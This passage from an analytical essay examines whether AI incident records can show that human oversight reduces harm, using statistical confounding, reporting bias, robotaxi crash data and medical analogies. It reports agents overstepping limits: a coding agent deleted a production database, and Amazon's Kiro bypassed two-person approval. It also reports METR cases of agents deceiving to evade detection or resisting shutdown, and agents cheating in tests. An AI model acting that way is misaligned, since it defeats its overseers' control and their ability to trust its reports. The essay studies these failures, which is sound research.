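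A count of oversight failures would not help much either without a record of how often oversight was used. If oversight becomes more common, it will have more opportunities to fail, so the number of failures could rise even while total harm falls.

Some failures are also easy to misread as evidence about human control. In many of the crashes that NHTSA investigated, the driver-assistance system handed control to the driver less than a second before impact. A record of who was in control at the moment of the crash would list the driver, even though the driver had no time to act.

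### Autonomy and harm in the same record

Several datasets contain both a measure of autonomy and some description of harm, so a researcher could in principle relate the two. CSET had earlier annotated incidents with three levels of autonomy, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* define by human oversight: no oversight while the system operates, a human on the loop, and a human in the loop. Two annotators classified each incident independently. These levels are closer to documented authority than most codes, though they describe what people could do rather than what was written down. The charts count each field separately, so they do not show whether harm was milder at any level. Combining the autonomy levels with MIT's severity scores would be easy, but interpreting the resulting pattern would be much harder.

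Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, compared incidents by autonomy. They selected 695 incidents from two repositories and coded 453 as low autonomy, where the user takes part in each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent leads and the user delegates, approves or observes. The two coders agreed very closely on autonomy level (a kappa of 0.95 on a fifth of the incidents). The researchers identified 12 ways in which the interaction between people and agents fails, such as users being unable to see what an agent is doing or to undo what it has done, and found all 12 at both levels of autonomy.

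The comparison concerns the form of these failures rather than their severity. In one high-autonomy incident, for example, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, which left no useful opportunity to intervene. Wang and colleagues draw no inference from the number of incidents at each level, because the numbers reflect what journalists and others reported. They say they used only two levels because incident reports rarely describe approval requirements and similar arrangements consistently enough for a finer division.

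These incidents, like those in the OECD's monitor, differ in kind as well as in autonomy. In one low-autonomy incident, a chatbot told a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there. In one high-autonomy incident, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Comparing average severity across autonomy levels could therefore make autonomy look safer than it is.

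The bias could also be in the opposite direction. In Perez's data, 81 of the 120 agentic incidents involved physical safety, and the agentic systems included cars and robots. If these incidents had higher severity scores than those involving non-agentic tools, part of the reason would be that a car, unlike a text generator, can run someone over. Comparing cars only with other cars would remove this source of bias.

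*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) has the largest dataset with information on both autonomy and harm. It covers 9,001 incidents from three databases, including 6,129 from the OECD's monitor. The coding instructions use the OECD's four autonomy levels and include a sensible rule that the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. They also separate physical injury from death, which gives at least a crude measure of severity. However, the study's purpose was to check whether companies had disclosed such risks to investors, and its main results do not relate autonomy to harm.

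Anyone using these data to study human oversight would first need to drop many incidents. Malicious actors and misuse account for 43% of the 9,001 incidents, and in those the human in the loop may be the person committing the fraud. For the rest, details about who had authority inside a company would mostly have to come from outsiders. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved, and the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of these.

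Incident records can also show human authority that had no effect on what happened. Wang and colleagues recount that Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its Kiro agent inherited an engineer's permissions, bypassed the requirement and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A coder who saw only the policy would record a severe incident with human approval, which counts as evidence against human authority, while one who saw only the agent's actions would record no approval, which counts as evidence for it. A study with many such cases could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on how they were coded.

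What would a proper test need? *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) predicts that more automation goes with a higher probability of harm, but leaves the test to future work and sets out the data it would require:

- more than 500 incidents from several sectors, at least 75 of them with low automation, which would give a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference;
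- automation levels coded by experts, with a kappa above 0.75;
- losses expressed in amounts that are comparable across kinds of harm;
- denominators for the deployments from which the incidents came.

Press reports seldom provide losses or denominators, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of incidents. Wang and colleagues already have 695 incidents, 453 of them at low autonomy, with good agreement between coders, although detecting a benefit smaller than threefold would take more incidents. Even a dataset with all of this information would not be enough to establish what effect human authority has, because it could still omit other safeguards, such as the payment cap in the invoice example.

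## Severity and the incidents missing from the record

A researcher who knew exactly who had authority over each system would still have to assume that recorded severity measures the harm oversight should reduce, and that the recorded incidents represent all deployments. Both assumptions are doubtful, largely because oversight can affect whether an event becomes an incident and whether anyone reports it.

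### How incidents get a severity score

Anyone who wants severity scores for the AI Incident Database will probably use the ones that the MIT AI Incident Tracker generates with a language model. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* now has 13 categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tool worked when the scale had ten categories. The model first read the raw reports, summarised the incident and listed the harms. In a separate step, it rated each harm from the structured list alone, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications. This separation helps in studying oversight because a news story praising an alert operator might otherwise lead the model to treat the incident as mild.

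Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few were much further off. Two points is half the range of a five-level scale. MIT now reports that the tool agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The article with the evidence has not yet appeared, and the comparison is less reassuring if experts often disagree.

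These errors would mostly average out in a large sample if they were random. Missing information is a more serious problem, because the "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being scored. If the press never learns how much money an AI agent sent to the wrong account, the incident may get the same score as one in which a clerk stopped the payment in time. Companies with written procedures may also be better at keeping such details out of the news, which would make their incidents look milder.

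Averages of these scores can mislead too, because the levels have an order but no fixed distances between them. Suppose two incidents with documented authority both score 3, while two without it score 1 and 4. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the incidents with authority look more severe. But if level 1 means a loss of £100 and each higher level means ten times the loss of the level below, the average losses are £10,000 with authority and £50,050 without it. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives this lack of fixed distances as a reason for methods that need only the order of the levels.

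The data, a June 2026 export from MIT's tracker, contain 30 severity scores for each of 1,498 incidents, covering direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten categories. A researcher could therefore define "severity" in many ways, and some definitions may produce results that favour authority by chance. Adding up the scores is not safe either, because Mylius does not claim that a given level is equally bad in different categories. A simple outcome chosen in advance, such as whether anybody died, would be more trustworthy than most combinations of the 30 scores.

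Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For 2024 they found two entries, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because three were composite entries, including one that drew on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. An average over entries would give one person's suicide the same weight as a statistic about thousands of people.

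### A scale that has oversight built in

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, grades severity differently. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the event. The tiers range from an agent staying within the bounds of its task to one resisting an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down.

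This suits METR's purpose, which is partly to judge how close agents have come to operating outside their developers' control. It would not suit a study of whether oversight reduces severity, because oversight, the supposed cause, is part of how severity is defined. If one company's overseers catch everything up to the second tier and another's catch everything up to the third, the incidents that escape the first are in tiers three and four, while those that escape the second are all in tier four. The company with better oversight therefore has uncaught incidents that are rated more severe on average, regardless of how much harm they did. Its caught incidents are also rated more severe, because only that company catches any in tier three.

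The scores are also weak evidence about harm. Eighteen of the 44 cases happened in METR's own capability tests, and METR chose them as the most interesting of a much larger number of cheating attempts. METR acknowledges that companies may have had much more severe incidents that they did not report or did not catch.

### What severity leaves out

A severity scale with none of these faults would still miss much of what oversight does. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah write the expected loss from a decision as a product of three terms:

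expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and automation level) × expected severity given harm

For the agent that pays invoices, the first term is the chance that it misreads an invoice. The middle term is the chance that money goes to the wrong account after a misreading, which depends on how much the agent can do without a person. The last term is the average loss when that happens.

The average severity of recorded incidents can reveal only the last term, because it leaves out every failure that caused no harm. But a person who checks an AI system's decisions mostly affects the middle term, the share of failures that cause harm. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this, perhaps unintentionally, with an imaginary lender that processes 1,000 credit applications a month and makes mistakes on 3% of them. If the process is almost fully automated, 85% of the mistakes take effect, causing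 25.5 harmful decisions a month. Human reviewers let only 15% through, which leaves 4.5. Each harmful decision costs $50,000 on average in both cases, so a comparison of average severity would show no difference, even though the reviewers cut the monthly loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000, or by 82%.

A company could measure the middle term by logging the mistakes that people caught before they took effect. Srivastava and Sah point to aviation, which has a mature system for reporting near misses confidentially. Records based on press reports contain few near misses.

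Some forms of oversight reduce severity. In 2012 a fault in new software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, cost the firm $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff halted it. Srivastava and Sah estimate that closer oversight, including the ability to halt trading within five minutes, would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. They attribute the whole reduction to a lower probability of harm, which they assume rather than measure. But a halt after five minutes would have limited the harm rather than prevented it, because at the average rate of loss the firm would already have lost about $49 million. They concede that severity may depend on automation, especially for agents whose mistakes compound over several actions before anyone notices.

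Comparisons of severity therefore favour oversight that limits harm over oversight that prevents it. In the invoice example, equal numbers of firms require approval for every payment, have a power to halt, or review logs weekly, and oversight saves an average of £6,000 per bad payment. But firms that require approval, the most effective arrangement, have no incidents to record, so they are missing from the comparison. Firms with a power to halt lose £2,000 per bad payment, and those with a weekly log review lose £10,000. Their average loss is £6,000, compared with £10,000 without oversight, so the apparent saving is only £4,000.

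### Effective oversight can make the record look worse

Oversight can also prevent some incidents and not others, which changes the mix that remains. Suppose there are 1,000 deployments without oversight and 1,000 similar ones with it, each with at most one incident. Without oversight, there are 100 mild incidents and 20 severe ones. Oversight prevents 80 of the mild ones and 10 of the severe ones.

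| | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mild incidents | 100 | 20 |
| Severe incidents | 20 | 10 |
| Severe share of all incidents | 17% | 33% |
| Severe incidents per 100 deployments | 2 | 1 |

Oversight could halve severe harm even as a recorded incident becomes twice as likely to be severe. This is plausible because overseers may be good at catching routine mistakes but much worse at catching fast or unfamiliar failures, such as when a coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds.

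In general, if oversight stops a share *m* of mild incidents and a share *s* of severe ones, it multiplies the ratio of severe to mild incidents by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *m*). Here that factor is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which raises the ratio from 0.2 to 0.5. Without a denominator, the record can show only this factor, not *m* or *s*. The factor would also be 2.5 if oversight stopped 60% of mild incidents and no severe ones, or 96% of mild incidents and 90% of severe ones. Severity data alone therefore cannot show whether oversight stopped none of the severe incidents or most of them.

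The same formula partly supports the argument from incident records. If oversight never causes incidents, *m* cannot be negative, so the factor can fall below 1 only if oversight prevents some severe incidents. A factor of one half would mean that oversight prevented at least half of them. So if the deployments are otherwise alike and every incident enters the record, milder incidents under oversight are good evidence of a benefit.

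Those conditions are hard to meet. Oversight causes some minor incidents itself, such as when a clerk halts a valid payment and a supplier goes unpaid. A large number of these would make the average incident less severe without preventing any serious harm. Incomplete reporting can have the same effect.

### Deployments that would have an incident either way

Comparing only deployments that would have had an incident with or without oversight would stop prevention from changing the mix of incidents, but incident data cannot identify all of these deployments. Membership in the group depends on what would have happened under both conditions, and each deployment experiences only one. In the example, if oversight never causes an incident, all 30 incidents that happened despite oversight belong to the group. About 30 of the 120 incidents without oversight should also belong, but nothing distinguishes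 them from the 90 that oversight would have prevented.

Identifying the group would not help much anyway. It has 20 mild and 10 severe incidents with or without oversight, so the comparison would show no effect. In this example, oversight's whole benefit is preventing incidents, and a comparison within the group can show only whether oversight limits the damage from incidents it fails to prevent.

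Research on the police has the same problem. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) examines studies that used records of police stops to estimate whether officers use more force because of a civilian's race. Officers typically don't record the people they see but do not stop. If race affects whom they stop, it also affects who appears in the data.

In a blog post about the article, Knox and colleagues describe a thought experiment. Researchers observe every encounter between officers and civilians, and the encounters are identical except for race. The officers stop white people only for serious violent crimes but stop black people whatever they are doing. If the researchers discard everyone the police did not stop, they will compare violent white criminals with black civilians who often pose no threat. Equal rates of force in the two groups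 could look like equal treatment, even though officers used much of that force against people they had no good reason to stop.

In the AI case, oversight corresponds to race, an incident to a stop, and severity to force. An incident that happens despite good oversight has passed a stricter filter, just as stops of white civilians have. It was probably faster, stranger or harder to spot than the typical incident in an unmonitored deployment.

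More detailed data on the recorded cases may not remove this bias. Knox and colleagues show that it can persist even if researchers control for everything that makes police encounters with white and minority civilians differ in the first place, because officers also react to unrecorded factors, such as a sense of threat. Likewise, two AI incidents may match on industry, company size and model but differ in how easily a person could have noticed the fault.

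Knox and colleagues also offer a more promising approach. In some medical trials, patients die before researchers can measure an outcome such as quality of life, which leaves the outcome undefined. In police data, however, someone whom the police did not stop experienced no force, so the outcome is zero. The average effect of race on the use of force across all encounters is therefore well defined, and they show that researchers could calculate it if they also had the total numbers of encounters with minority and with white civilians in comparable circumstances. Similarly, an incident that oversight prevented caused no harm, so its outcome is also zero.

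For AI, the missing numbers are the counts of comparable deployments with and without authority. Anyone who knew that the example had 1,000 of each could see that severe incidents fell from 2% to 1%. But the method also requires records of every use of force. Knox and colleagues consider complete records plausible for many large police departments, which require officers to file reports and whose conduct the press watches closely. Complete records are much less plausible for AI incidents, most of which no one has a duty to report.

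### When authority changes only the reporting

Differences in reporting can make authority appear beneficial even when it isn't. Suppose authority has no effect on harm, so 100 mild and 20 severe incidents occur in each group of 1,000 deployments. Firms with documented authority also keep logs and assign someone to notice mishaps, so all their incidents are recorded. At the other firms, all the severe incidents are recorded, but only 25 of the mild ones are.

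| | With authority | Without authority |
|---|---|---|
| Mild incidents that happened | 100 | 100 |
| Mild incidents in the record | 100 | 25 |
| Severe incidents in the record | 20 | 20 |
| Severe share of the record | 17% | 44% |

The incidents with documented authority look much milder, exactly as in the argument from incident records, although the authority is useless.

Dividing all recorded incidents by the number of deployments would produce the opposite error. Firms with authority would have 12 recorded incidents per 100 deployments and the others 4.5, so authority would appear to cause incidents. Counting only severe incidents per deployment gives the right answer both here (no difference) and in the earlier example (a reduction by half). This works as long as the incidents are too serious to overlook or conceal, which is another reason to count deaths rather than use a broad severity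 score.

Hospital studies suggest that differences in reporting and detection can be large enough to matter. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, set out to test whether better-led hospital units made fewer drug errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, she compared eight units in two hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. The rates they found ranged across the units from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days.

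Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Edmondson argued that people in those units were more willing to report mistakes. Consistent with this, the correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31 for those that chart review also found. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and this ranking closely matched the error rates. With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that were detected.

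A far larger study found a similar problem with detection. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined blood clots after surgery in 954,926 discharges from 2,786 American hospitals. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those with the fewest (95.5% against 93.3%), yet recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients against 4.8). The likely reason is that some hospitals look harder for clots. The quarter of hospitals that scanned patients least recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients, compared with 13.5 in the quarter that scanned most.

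Hospitals that scanned more seem to have recorded more clots partly because they searched more. The hospitals that scanned least recorded about one clot for every six scans, and those that scanned most recorded one for every twelve. If doctors had ordered more scans only because more of their patients had clots, the yield should not have halved. Bilimoria and colleagues also adjusted the clot rates for patients' risk, which weakens that explanation.

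In both studies, the better-run places looked worse because researchers counted events. If the extra events were mostly minor, the same places would have looked better had the researchers compared average severity. Someone who oversees an AI system could affect detection by noticing more mishaps, and reporting by having a procedure for passing them on.

This bias should be strongest in records where companies report their own incidents. A press-based database depends on what becomes public, and a company's careful internal log may never be published. Good oversight could even reduce press coverage of minor incidents, if staff fix them before customers notice.

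### Press reports against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check how well a press-based record reflects events, because California required companies testing them to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state received as many as 22 collision reports in a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in more than half of the months.

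The monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.123. Slow press reporting did not explain this, since shifting the database's counts by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months in each record into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of incidents. The records were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.062). The collision reports shifted to a new level on five dates, but only two of these shifts appeared in the database. The shift that probably reflects the suspension of Cruise's driverless cars in 2023 did not appear there.

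The mismatch is partly due to differences in coverage, since the database includes incidents involving Teslas with a supervising driver and a few cars outside California. Chance would also weaken the correlation, even if journalists picked collisions at random, because there are so few incidents a month.

Abraham and colleagues compared the number of incidents, not their severity. The monthly counts could diverge this much even if journalists covered every serious crash and ignored every minor one. A more relevant test would check whether the database includes each collision in the state's reports that injured somebody. Until someone does that, the comparison is strong evidence against using press-based counts to measure how often incidents happen, but weaker evidence about whether severe incidents are missing.

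Abraham and colleagues think that experts who read the reports and know the industry can still use the database to identify important changes. They did so themselves by tracing when companies began and stopped operating in California. This is a reasonable use, but it relies on outside knowledge about deployments, which a study of oversight would also need.

Mengesha and colleagues expect press-based databases to over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and to under-represent chronic or diffuse harms. Such a record may be adequate for studying a safety driver's effect on fatal crashes, but it would be poor for studying oversight of a system like the Dutch benefits algorithm, whose harm built up slowly. The newer reporting laws may not fill the gap, because neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires authorities to publish the reports they receive.

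Because incident records are incomplete, Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends over time rather than absolute numbers. If journalists miss the same share of incidents every year, the trend will still be right. Comparing deployments with and without authority would require a similar assumption, that the same share of incidents is missing from both groups. That assumption is doubtful, because in the hospital studies, how closely people watched affected how much they found. A researcher could instead calculate the range of effects consistent with a given number of missing incidents, though the range widens as that number grows.

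## Oversight assigned by risk and by organisational maturity

Even if an incident record were complete, with sound severity scores and correct labels for human authority, the argument would still need its fourth premise, that deployments with and without oversight are otherwise alike. They usually aren't, because decisions about where to put oversight depend on factors that also affect harm. The most important are probably how dangerous the system seems and how well run the organisation is, and these usually bias the comparison in opposite directions.

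### Confounding by indication

In medicine, an indication is a doctor's reason for prescribing a treatment. Confounding by indication occurs when that reason is related to the outcome. COX-2 inhibitors, for example, are painkillers that are relatively gentle on the stomach, so doctors are more likely to prescribe them to patients at risk of stomach bleeding. These patients bleed more than average anyway, so the drug can appear to cause bleeding, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

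Of the 117 articles reviewed in *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*, 38 mentioned confounding by indication, more than mentioned any other form of confounding. Some epidemiologists call it "intractable". According to *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, it is hard to measure because it depends on what a doctor expects to happen to a particular patient. An AI deployment can have the same problem. A manager who is worried by a demonstration of a payment agent may ask a clerk to monitor it. Incident reports will not mention that worry, though it may well be justified.

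Three other problems look similar but have different remedies.

Confounding by severity is a special case in which everyone has the same condition but doctors treat the sicker patients differently. Doctors often prescribe insulin in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high, so insulin may seem to cause heart attacks. "Severity" means how bad things were before treatment, not how much harm followed. If several hospitals used the same AI triage tool and only the one with the sickest patients had a nurse check its output, comparing those hospitals would not remove this confounding, even though the tool was the same.

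In reverse causation, the harm comes first and leads to the oversight. For example, a firm loses £10,000, appoints a clerk to prevent a repeat, and then appears in a researcher's data with both documented authority and a severe incident. Reliable dates solve this problem, but they do not solve confounding by indication. The loss that led the firm to appoint the clerk may also be a sign that its agent is unreliable and will fail again.

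The two can be hard to tell apart. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a Finnish study in which men taking diuretics died of prostate cancer at 2.61 times the rate of non-users. The ratio was highest, at 3.17, among men who had taken a low dose for a year or less before the end of follow-up, which suggests that many were already seriously ill when they started the drug.

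Selection bias concerns which cases enter the data, not which cases get oversight. Choosing at random which firms get a clerk would remove the other biases on average, but not selection bias, because journalists would still hear about only some of the losses.

### How people assign oversight in practice

Lawmakers deliberately tie oversight to risk. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* lists healthcare, critical infrastructure, employment, education and law enforcement among the sectors in which the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The requirement does not cover low-risk systems such as spam filters. If companies comply, systems with documented oversight authority will on average be able to do more damage than systems without it.

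Companies would have a reason to give riskier systems more oversight even without a law. In the same paper's model, a company picks the level of automation that minimises its total costs, including the cost of overseers and the expected cost of harm. That level falls as failures become more likely or more harmful. Confounding by indication can therefore arise without anyone making a mistake, because sensible people assign overseers where they expect oversight to matter.

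The evidence on how people supervise AI agents in practice is less clear. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic's model Claude rated each action's risk and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while routine checks of whether a computer system was running scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy.

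Those two examples suggest that people supervise riskier actions more closely, and few groups of actions scored high for both risk and autonomy. But few scored high for risk at all, so few would have scored high for both even if people ignored risk. One exception was planting disguised backdoors to steal access keys, which scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, although Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

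About 73% of the actions appeared to have some human involvement. This is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic broke the figure down by complexity but not by risk. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If complex tasks also go wrong more often or more seriously, the lower human involvement in them would make oversight look better than it is, the opposite of confounding by indication.

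Oversight also varies with user experience, but the direction depends on whether it is measured by approvals or by interruptions. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, newcomers let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. If experienced users also have fewer accidents, approvals would appear to cause accidents and interruptions would appear to prevent them, even if neither had any effect.

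Both trends have other possible explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Changes over time can also mislead. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. It seems more likely that the agent improved and needed less correction than that fewer interventions raised its success rate.

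### Robotaxis with and without a safety monitor

When a company chooses to keep a person in a self-driving taxi, the system is usually less proven, as with California's test cars. Regulation can also lead to human supervision of less proven systems. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, notes that Tesla's Cybercabs in Philadelphia have human supervision because Tesla has no licence to run them there without it.

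Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, allows a rough comparison of crashes with and without a safety monitor in the front seat. The service began with monitors in June 2025, and Tesla started to remove them on 22 January 2026. *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) counts the crashes up to mid-January. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts the driverless crashes up to September, using the reports that companies file with NHTSA.

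| | With a monitor | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Miles | about 800,000 (estimated) | nearly 2 million |
| Miles per crash | about 57,000 | about 83,000 |

Tesla's cars had about 46% more crashes per mile with a monitor aboard, but this doesn't show that the monitors caused crashes. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The software may also have improved between the periods with and without monitors, and Tesla may have removed the monitors first where driving was easiest.

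Figures for the driverless cars alone suggest that such changes matter. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports Tesla's mileage as of its July earnings call. Motorhead counts six driverless crashes by the end of June, so Tesla's "zero notable incidents" must exclude minor crashes. If the 380,000 miles also run to the end of June, the driverless cars had one crash per 63,000 miles up to then and one per 90,000 in the next three months. That change, among cars that all lacked monitors, is about as large as the difference between cars with and without them.

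A comparison between companies is even less informative. Electrek, a news site, calculated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 62,500 miles early on, with a monitor aboard who could stop the car, while Waymo's crashed once every 98,600 miles with no monitor aboard. But Waymo's cars had covered over 125 million driverless miles, and Tesla's robotaxis had driven 250,000 miles in all. In this case the more experienced company uses less supervision. Electrek also points out that there are no data on how many crashes Tesla's monitors prevented, which would be the most useful figure.

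Waymo has run its cars both with and without supervision, so a comparison within the company would remove some of these differences. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 89 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police, 64 in driverless operation and 25 under supervision. The driverless cars covered about 50 million miles, but companies do not have to report their mileage, and IIHS gives no figure for supervised miles. The supervised cars had the higher crash rate only if they drove less than about 20 million miles.

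Even with that number, the comparison would need to account for where the cars drove. Waymo's driverless cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers did in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. If Waymo did most of its supervised driving in harder cities, the supervised cars would look worse for that reason alone.

Speed can have a similar effect, because cars that people are testing at high speed will tend to have worse crashes whether or not the supervision helps. Of the eight Cybercab crashes that Loynds describes, four involved driverless cars and four involved supervised cars. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, the driverless cars were travelling at no more than about 8 km/h (5 mph), while both crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed runs with a test driver. Loynds instead attributes one of the injuries to a 5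 mph crash in Austin, but the fastest of the eight crashes, at 53 mph in Florida, did involve a supervised car.

Confounding by indication can also occur within a single journey. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. In four of them, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself when the operator took over, so these operators were dealing with situations the software had failed to handle. Loynds remarks that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out takeovers that ended without one.

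### How useful oversight can look harmful

A hypothetical example in which the true effect of oversight is known shows how large this bias can be. Suppose there are 2,000 deployments, half with high stakes, such as medical decisions, and half with low stakes. Each has exactly one incident, and every incident is recorded, so the share of deployments with severe harm equals the share of recorded incidents that are severe. Oversight halves the risk of severe harm in both groups, but companies assign it to 80% of the high-stakes deployments and only 20% of the low-stakes ones.

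| Severe harm | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Low stakes | 16 of 800 (2%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| All deployments | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) |

Overall, severe harm is 46% more common in deployments with oversight, even though oversight halves it in each group. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because most deployments with oversight have high stakes and most of those without it have low stakes.

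As before, we can separate the effect of oversight from the gap that would have existed without it. Without their overseers, 164 of the 1,000 deployments with oversight (16.4%) would have had severe harm, so oversight reduced their rate by 8.2 percentage points. But if no deployment had had oversight, their rate would have been 10.8 points higher than that of the other deployments. Adding −8.2 and +10.8 gives the observed difference of +2.6 points.

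### How useless oversight can look protective

Organisational maturity is the general quality of an organisation's staff, testing, procedures and record keeping. A mature firm is more likely to write down who may stop its AI systems. It is also more likely to test them properly, cap payments and keep backups, so it may have fewer severe incidents even if its overseers achieve nothing. The payment cap in the invoice example is one of many safeguards that maturity makes more likely.

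Now suppose the stakes are the same everywhere and oversight has no effect. Severe harm occurs in 2% of deployments at mature firms and 10% at other firms. Oversight is present in 80% of deployments at mature firms and 20% at other firms.

| Severe harm | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mature firms | 4 of 200 (2%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Other firms | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
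| All deployments | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |

Severe harm appears to be 57% less common with oversight. A regulator who believed this figure might require every firm to appoint an overseer without improving anything. Infosys reported a much smaller reduction in severity, 18%, among the firms with the fullest controls, so differences in maturity could plausibly explain all of it. If mature firms also report more of their minor incidents, their incidents would look even milder.

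### A placebo that seemed to save lives

A drug trial found a surprisingly large difference in survival between people who followed instructions and people who didn't, which makes a fivefold difference in risk between careful and careless firms seem less extreme. The trial, the Coronary Drug Project, recruited 8,341 men who had had heart attacks and tested five treatments against a placebo. A 1980 analysis reported that men who took their placebo faithfully survived more often than men who did not. Faithful meant taking at least 80% of the pills, and about a third of the placebo group took fewer, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*.

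Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, recount that five-year survival was 10.9 percentage points higher among men who took their placebo regularly than among those who did not. Within five years, 20.9% of the whole placebo group died, compared with 20.0% of the men assigned to clofibrate, one of the drugs. The gap within the placebo group was therefore about 12 times the difference between placebo and drug. A placebo is very unlikely to prevent that many deaths, so the men who took it regularly must have differed from the others in their health, their habits or both.

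This happened even though the trial had already screened out unreliable men by requiring every participant to take at least 80% of his placebo pills for two months before it began. Similarly, comparing only firms that have passed a basic audit would not guarantee that the remaining differences between them are small.

*Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* lists other studies with similar results. In one trial, women who took less than 80% of their placebo had twice the hip fracture rate and 1.56 times the death rate of women who took more of it. In another study, people who took their placebo more faithfully had better outcomes for road and workplace accidents, which seems to reflect carefulness more than good health. (Researchers sometimes use negative controls to look deliberately for effects that the treatment could not have caused.) But faithful placebo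 takers did not have fewer fractures of every kind, so the bias can vary a lot between outcomes in the same population.

For many years the Coronary Drug Project was a standard example in arguments against adjusting for such differences, because the 1980 analysis had adjusted for many of them without removing the gap. Murray and Hernán are more optimistic about adjustment. Their first re-analysis used newer methods and reduced the gap from 10.9 points to 2.5. In 2018 they also accounted for the timing of deaths and estimated the gap at between −0.7 and 4.5 points, with a main estimate of almost exactly zero.

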